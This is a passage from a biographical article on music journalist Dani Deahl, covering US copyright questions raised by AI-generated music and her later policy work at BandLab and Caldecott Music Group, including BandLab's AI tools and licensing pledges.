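This has held up well. For recordings, section 114(b) of the Copyright Act explicitly lets anyone imitate an existing master, as long as they record new sounds rather than copy the original. In its report on AI training, the Copyright Office agreed that copyright doesn't protect style as such, but argued that large numbers of imitations could damage the market for the originals and that this should count against a developer claiming fair use. The labels are making a similar argument against Suno. If it succeeds, anyone could still imitate Beyoncé's style, but Botyoncé's ability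 to produce endless imitations would make it harder to defend the copying used to train it.

**Using the artist's name.** Rose warned that selling the song as Beyoncé's sound without her consent could violate trademark law or her rights over her own persona. This was hypothetical in 2019. *Fake Drake* (2025), an article in the Southern California Law Review, recounts how "Heart on My Sleeve", an AI imitation of Drake and The Weeknd, spread across TikTok in April 2023. Lee (2024), in the Yale Law Journal Forum, describes how 2Pac's estate later got Drake to withdraw a recording with an AI clone of the dead rapper's voice.

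The estate relied on copyright and on the right of publicity, which lets people control commercial use of their identity. Legal experts disagreed about whether either claim would have succeeded. The right of publicity comes from state law, so the outcome can depend on where the case is heard. Tennessee passed a law in 2024 that expressly protects a person's voice, and the Copyright Office recommended a federal law the same year.

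**Proving what was in the training data.** Someone who sues over a copied song normally has to show that the other side had a chance to hear it. Jonathan Bailey of the audio company iZotope told Deahl that a neural network is "ultimately just a collection of numerical weights", so nobody can open it and read a list of the songs it was trained on. A company could also call its system a trade secret, and Becker thought only the biggest artists could afford to fight for access.

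In Suno's case the problem has proved smaller than they feared. The company admits that it trained its models on millions of recordings and took audio from YouTube with a downloading tool, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It had told the court in 2024 that its training data included essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, so it would be hard for Suno to deny having copied any well-known song. But the admissions came in response to lawsuits from some of the largest companies in music, which tends to support Becker's point about cost.

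### Who is the author?

Deahl's last question was whether anyone would own Botyoncé's songs. In its annual report for 1965, the Copyright Office said it had received an application for a musical composition made by a computer, and that it expected more. Deahl noted that over half a century later, the word "human" still didn't appear in US copyright law.

The nearest precedent involved a monkey. A crested macaque had taken photographs of itself with a photographer's camera, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against the monkey. The judges reasoned partly that words such as "children" and "spouse" in the statute implied human authors. (Strictly, the court held that animals could not sue under the Copyright Act, and it didn't decide who owned the pictures.)

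Warner needed a songwriter for each of Endel's 600 tracks to register the copyrights, and Endel did not know whom to name. It eventually credited all six of its employees on every track. Its founder, Oleg Stavitsky, told The Verge that he now had songwriting credits "even though I don't know how to write a song".

Courts have since confirmed that US copyright protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his software listed as the only author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in March 2025, noting that the Copyright Act ties the length of copyright to an author's life and mentions an author's heirs. A year later the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide whether Thaler himself could be the author, because he had raised that argument too late.

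The Copyright Office addressed that harder question in a January 2025 report. It concluded that, with current tools, writing prompts does not give a person enough control to count as the author of the result. People can still own what they add, such as lyrics, a vocal performance, or a creative selection and arrangement of the material. Southern would therefore own her words and singing on "Break Free", but probably not any passage she left as Amper made it.

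Endel's six songwriters would have more trouble claiming copyright. If software generated the audio at the click of a button, they could claim little for cutting it up and mastering it, although they could still own anything they composed and fed into the system. The masters that Endel was careful to keep may have had little copyright protection in the United States.

Klaris worried that denying rights to the people behind the software would remove their incentive to create. The Copyright Office considered such arguments and found no case for extra protection. AI songs are now reaching Deezer at such a rate that a shortage does not seem to be the immediate danger.

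Deahl made the law on authorship sound less certain than it was. As her article reported, the Copyright Office's staff manual already had a section on human authorship that excluded works a machine produced without creative input from a person. The law was unsettled mainly on AI training, where most questions are still open.

### The podcast and later citations

Deahl also discussed these subjects on Ari Herstand's podcast, Ari's Take. According to the timestamps in the episode notes, they spent about ten minutes on AI in music, five on whether it would take over live DJing, and 15 on who owns a song that a person creates together with AI. The notes list the topics but not her answers.

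Her articles were cited outside the music press. Futurism's *AI-Generated Music* covered the copyright story on the day it appeared and highlighted Bailey's description of the situation as "a total legal clusterfuck". Charles W. Bailey Jr.'s *We've Been Warned about AI and Music for over 50 Years*, on a digital scholarship site, linked to it. The Endel article is in the references of *An Algorithm…with a Record Deal?*, a piece of Harvard coursework that gives its year as 2021. Her biographies mention citations in law reviews and hearings, but none has been confirmed for her articles on AI.

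## Roles at Output, BandLab, Caldecott Music Group and the Recording Academy

By March 2021 Deahl had moved to Output, a music software company. As Editorial Director, she led content strategy with artists including Lucky Daye, Richie Souf and Krewella, according to Music Business Worldwide. Her next employer, BandLab Technologies, hired her in 2022 as Head of Communications and Creator Insights.

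BandLab first described her vaguely, as a "prominent cultural liaison". According to a later Reeperbahn Festival profile, she runs the company's messaging and analyses data on industry trends.

At The Verge, Deahl tested music-making software and reported on the companies behind it. She now speaks for one such company, BandLab, which has a commercial interest in what she tells people about AI. Most accounts of her work since The Verge come from her employers or from conference profiles, which speakers usually supply themselves. These sources are reliable enough on titles and dates, but less reliable on her influence.

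### BandLab and its parent company

BandLab is an app and website that combines a digital audio workstation (DAW), which is software for recording and arranging tracks, with a social network where users publish songs to a feed. The basic version is free. In mid-2024 a paid membership cost $14.95 a month and included distribution to Spotify and Apple Music, according to *BandLab Technologies and AI-generated music* (2024), a profile of the company in the newsletter 6 'P's in AI Pods.

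The business started in 2015 and is based in Singapore. In April 2022, the year Deahl joined, it reported 50 million users and a valuation of $315 million. By July 2025 it claimed more than 100 million users. The Straits Times describes these as registered users in *Singapore music-makers like Yung Raja and Jack Neo in tune with AI* (2025), so the number who still make music there could be much smaller.

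BandLab Technologies also owns the desktop DAW Cakewalk, the beat marketplace Airbit, and ReverbNation, which sells services to artists. BandLab Technologies is one of three divisions of Caldecott Music Group. The other two are NME Networks, which publishes NME, Guitar.com and MusicTech, and Vista Musical Instruments, which includes the instrument shop chain Swee Lee and guitar brands such as Harmony.

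On 20 January 2026 Caldecott announced Deahl's promotion to Vice President of Creator Policy and Corporate Affairs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Dani Deahl promoted to Vice President of Creator Policy & Corporate Affairs*. She kept her BandLab post and oversees policy strategy across all three Caldecott divisions. Caldecott did not explain what policy strategy involves for a guitar brand or a music magazine. The work probably centers on AI and creators' rights, since Meng Ru Kuok, who runs both Caldecott and BandLab, called her "instrumental" in how the group deals with them. Deahl said she would bring "an artist's perspective" to the company.

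Deahl now works on policy for a group that makes music software and owns magazines that write about it. Nothing in the announcement suggests that she has a say in what NME or MusicTech publish.

The announcement credited Deahl with helping to develop BandLab's approach to generative AI tools. The company's own documents explain much of that approach but not her part in it.

### SongStarter: what it does and who owns the result

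BandLab's best-known AI tool is SongStarter, which gives users a short piece of music to build on. According to BandLab's help page *Generate Ideas with SongStarter AI*, users pick a genre, press a button and choose among three variations. They can also change the mood, tempo and key, ask for new ideas, and open the result in BandLab's studio.

BandLab built the tool with Google on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, according to launch text carried by Rekkerd, a music software site. Music In Africa's *BandLab launches AI-powered music idea generator* also mentions TensorFlow. The choice of software doesn't indicate what music the tool learned from.

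In June 2024, 6 'P's in AI Pods found no information on the training data for any of BandLab's AI tools. It also noted that the company had no certificate from Fairly Trained, a non-profit that checks whether AI companies had permission to use their training data. Certification is voluntary, so the lack of a certificate doesn't prove that BandLab used unlicensed music. Training data was central to Deahl's 2019 article on AI and copyright, but BandLab does not identify SongStarter's training data on its help page or in its main AI announcements.

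BandLab has also described ownership in different ways. At launch, it said the patterns were "for users to keep, royalty-free". Its help page now says "you won't own the rights to the generated track", though users can use it without paying fees or royalties to "the original creator". The two statements are consistent if "keep" only meant permission to use the music, but someone reading only the launch text could easily have expected to own it.

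It isn't clear how much of its music SongStarter composes anew for each user. The help page calls its ideas "pre-made", while BandLab's App Store listing calls it an "AI music generator" offering "unique compositions".

Suppose a singer takes a beat and chords from SongStarter, writes words and a melody, and records a vocal. Under BandLab's general rule, users own the copyright in what they create, so she owns her words, melody and vocal. She can release the song without paying for the backing, but she doesn't own the backing and probably couldn't stop another user from releasing a different song over it. In the United States, the human authorship requirement might leave her in much the same position anyway. If she lets other users "fork" her project (copy it and build on it), she gives them a licence that may extend to commercial use.

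### BandLab's pledges and the Universal agreement

In August 2023 BandLab became the first music creation platform to support the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of more than 150 organisations with principles for using AI responsibly. BandLab Technologies announced this in *BandLab Advocates for Ethical AI in Music Creation at Ai4 Conference* (2023). It added that the amount of music made with its AI tools had grown fifteenfold in a year, but gave no starting figure.

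The Recording Academy had helped launch the campaign, and Deahl was a governor of its Chicago chapter that year. She may have helped bring the two organisations together, but neither credits her with it.

That October the company announced that Drew Silverstein had joined as senior adviser on AI, innovation and strategy (BandLab Technologies, 12 October 2023). Silverstein had co-founded Amper Music, whose software Deahl tried for The Verge in 2018. 6 'P's in AI Pods dates the advisory role to March 2022, and Kuok said that Silverstein's advice had already contributed to the company's work on AI. So Deahl was at most one of several people shaping the approach, which fits Caldecott's statement that she "helped".

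Six days later came the agreement with Universal Music Group, the world's largest music company. BandLab Technologies, in its announcement of 18 October 2023, described "plans" for a strategic relationship on AI. The two companies said they would:

- promote ethical uses of AI and protect the rights of artists and songwriters
- develop "pro-creator standards" for new technology
- look for commercial and marketing opportunities for Universal's artists and BandLab's users

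The announcement includes no licence to use Universal's catalogue, no payments or deadlines, and no text of the standards. The companies may have a private contract with firmer commitments, but what they published gives artists little to hold them to.

Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. According to *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Manatt, Universal licensed recordings and compositions for Udio's new subscription service, which would use AI trained on licensed music.

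BandLab Technologies' *BandLab Expands Licensing Platform to Connect Artists and Rights Holders* (2025) announced BandLab's most concrete AI policy on 1 July 2025. The company added an option to mark songs "Open to AI licensing" to its existing service for licensing music to film, television, games and apps. Marking a song puts its rights holder in a database where AI companies can look for training data, but the rights holder has to approve each deal before the song can be used. An artist could therefore agree to help train a drum generator and turn down an offer from a company that imitates singers.

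This is a sensible way to ask for consent, and it is open to independent artists as well as labels. But BandLab announced no prices and named no AI company that had signed up. An artist with twenty songs will have little power to negotiate with a company that wants millions of songs. The policy covers music that other companies license through BandLab, so it leaves open what BandLab used to train SongStarter.

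None of these four announcements mentions Deahl, and Kuok speaks for the company in all of them. This is weak evidence about her role, since a head of communications often prepares such announcements and leaves the quotes to the chief executive, so she may well have written parts of them. The public evidence shows her explaining BandLab's AI policy, but her employer is the only source for the claim that she helped shape it.

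### Deahl's statements on AI since 2022

Deahl has spoken at many events for BandLab, but few published sources record what she said about AI. At the SXSW festival in 2023, she was on a panel with Daniel Rowland of the music software company LANDR, Michael Turbot of Sony Computer Science Laboratories and Bill Hochberg, who worked at a law firm. SXSW's programme entry, *Can Robots Create Life-Changing Songs?*, lists questions about whether a computer could write a song that makes people cry and when imitation becomes copyright infringement. It doesn't include the panel's answers, though Deahl had written about the copyright question in 2019.

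The best record is a machine-made transcript, in *The State of Creativity in Music Tech* (Doades, 2023), of a panel Deahl moderated at the 2023 Music Tectonics conference. She mostly asked questions. She asked which ethical considerations mattered as AI took a larger part in making music, and how to balance machine assistance with human creativity. She then asked each panellist to describe a choice their company had made about AI and explain why.

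Matt Henninger said the music app Moises had released 11 voice models licensed from singers and that, after a one-time fee, it would pass all the revenue from each model to the singer. At $50 a model, 1,000 sales would bring in $50,000. Deahl also asked what responsibility music technology companies had to reach underserved communities.

Deahl described BandLab's approach when someone from a music education charity asked how students should use AI. She said the company joked that there was a reason it had called the tool "Song Starter and not Song Finisher". Song Starter produced only a few bars of MIDI on perhaps four or five tracks. She argued that a starting point helped because beginners find music production intimidating, especially the look of a DAW. She also said users could type in a few lines of text. That option is not on the current help page, so BandLab may have changed the tool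 since.

Deahl said that people who began a project in SongStarter were 80 percent more likely to publish a song on their feed. This is a relative increase, so if people normally published 10 of every 100 projects, they would publish 18 of every 100 begun in SongStarter. The figure doesn't prove that SongStarter caused the difference, because the people who choose it may already be keener to publish.

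Kuok put this slightly differently to The Straits Times in July 2025, saying that these users were 80 percent more likely to *finish* a song. People can publish a rough sketch or keep a finished song private, so Deahl's wording is probably closer to what BandLab can measure.

Kuok also used the "SongFinisher" line in an AFP interview, which eNCA published as *Music platform CEO says AI is not the enemy*. The line is a company message, and Deahl may have helped write it, given her job. It also matches the view she reached in 2018, before she worked for any music software company, that AI could be an ordinary aid to musicians.

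Rowland, also on this panel, agreed with Deahl about SongStarter and dismissed software that turns typed instructions into whole songs as a novelty that nobody cared about. The AI hits of 2025 and 2026 have since proved him wrong. Deahl asked for the next question without challenging him.

Deahl also said that younger listeners expect to take part in making music, and that friends of hers had won album deals because sped-up versions of songs spread on TikTok. She treated this mainly as an opportunity and didn't discuss who should own or earn money from a version that a fan makes without permission.

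Other appearances are known only from descriptions. She led a session at Sørveiv, a Norwegian music conference, in 2023 on technology that included "ethical AI tools", according to Sørveiv's *Reshaping The Music Industry*. Sørveiv's profile of her also lists a session on changing music law in Europe and the United States. The notes to an undated podcast, JM International's *Exploring the Sonic Frontier with Dani Deahl (BandLab)*, mention "co-creative AI tools for musicians and non-musicians".

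Her latest listed appearance was a Mondo.NYC panel on 14 October 2026 about music technology that puts artists first. Its topics included "agentic DAWs", in which AI does production tasks by itself. None of these sources records her view on whether AI companies need permission to train on music, the main issue in the lawsuits against Suno.

### Recording Academy posts

Deahl was vice president of the Recording Academy's Chicago chapter while at The Verge, and was president of its board when BandLab hired her in 2022. SXSW's 2023 speaker profile lists her as a governor, which is a member of a local chapter's board. The president leads that board, so she probably finished her term as president and stayed on as a governor. Her website lists her as an elected trustee as of 2024. Trustees represent their chapters on the national board, which oversees the whole Academy.

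Deahl describes her work as a trustee as outreach and professional development for the music community. According to Sørveiv's profile, she advocated for the rights of musicians in the Midwest as a governor. Neither account names a programme she ran or a law she worked on, so it is hard to judge what she achieved in these roles.

Her two roles could also conflict. The Academy represents music professionals, while BandLab sells them software and makes deals with record companies. The two organizations agree on the Human Artistry Campaign, but they might agree less about how much a company should have to disclose about its training data.

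The biography on Deahl's own site, as stored in August 2026, lists the trustee post but leaves out BandLab and Caldecott. Mondo.NYC's speaker profile lists both jobs alongside her music. The site's biography mentions 2024, so it was written or updated after she joined BandLab. She may keep the site for her work as a DJ, and people booking a show would have little interest in a policy job. But the biography calls her an "artist advocate" and doesn't mention that she also speaks for a company that sells software to artists.
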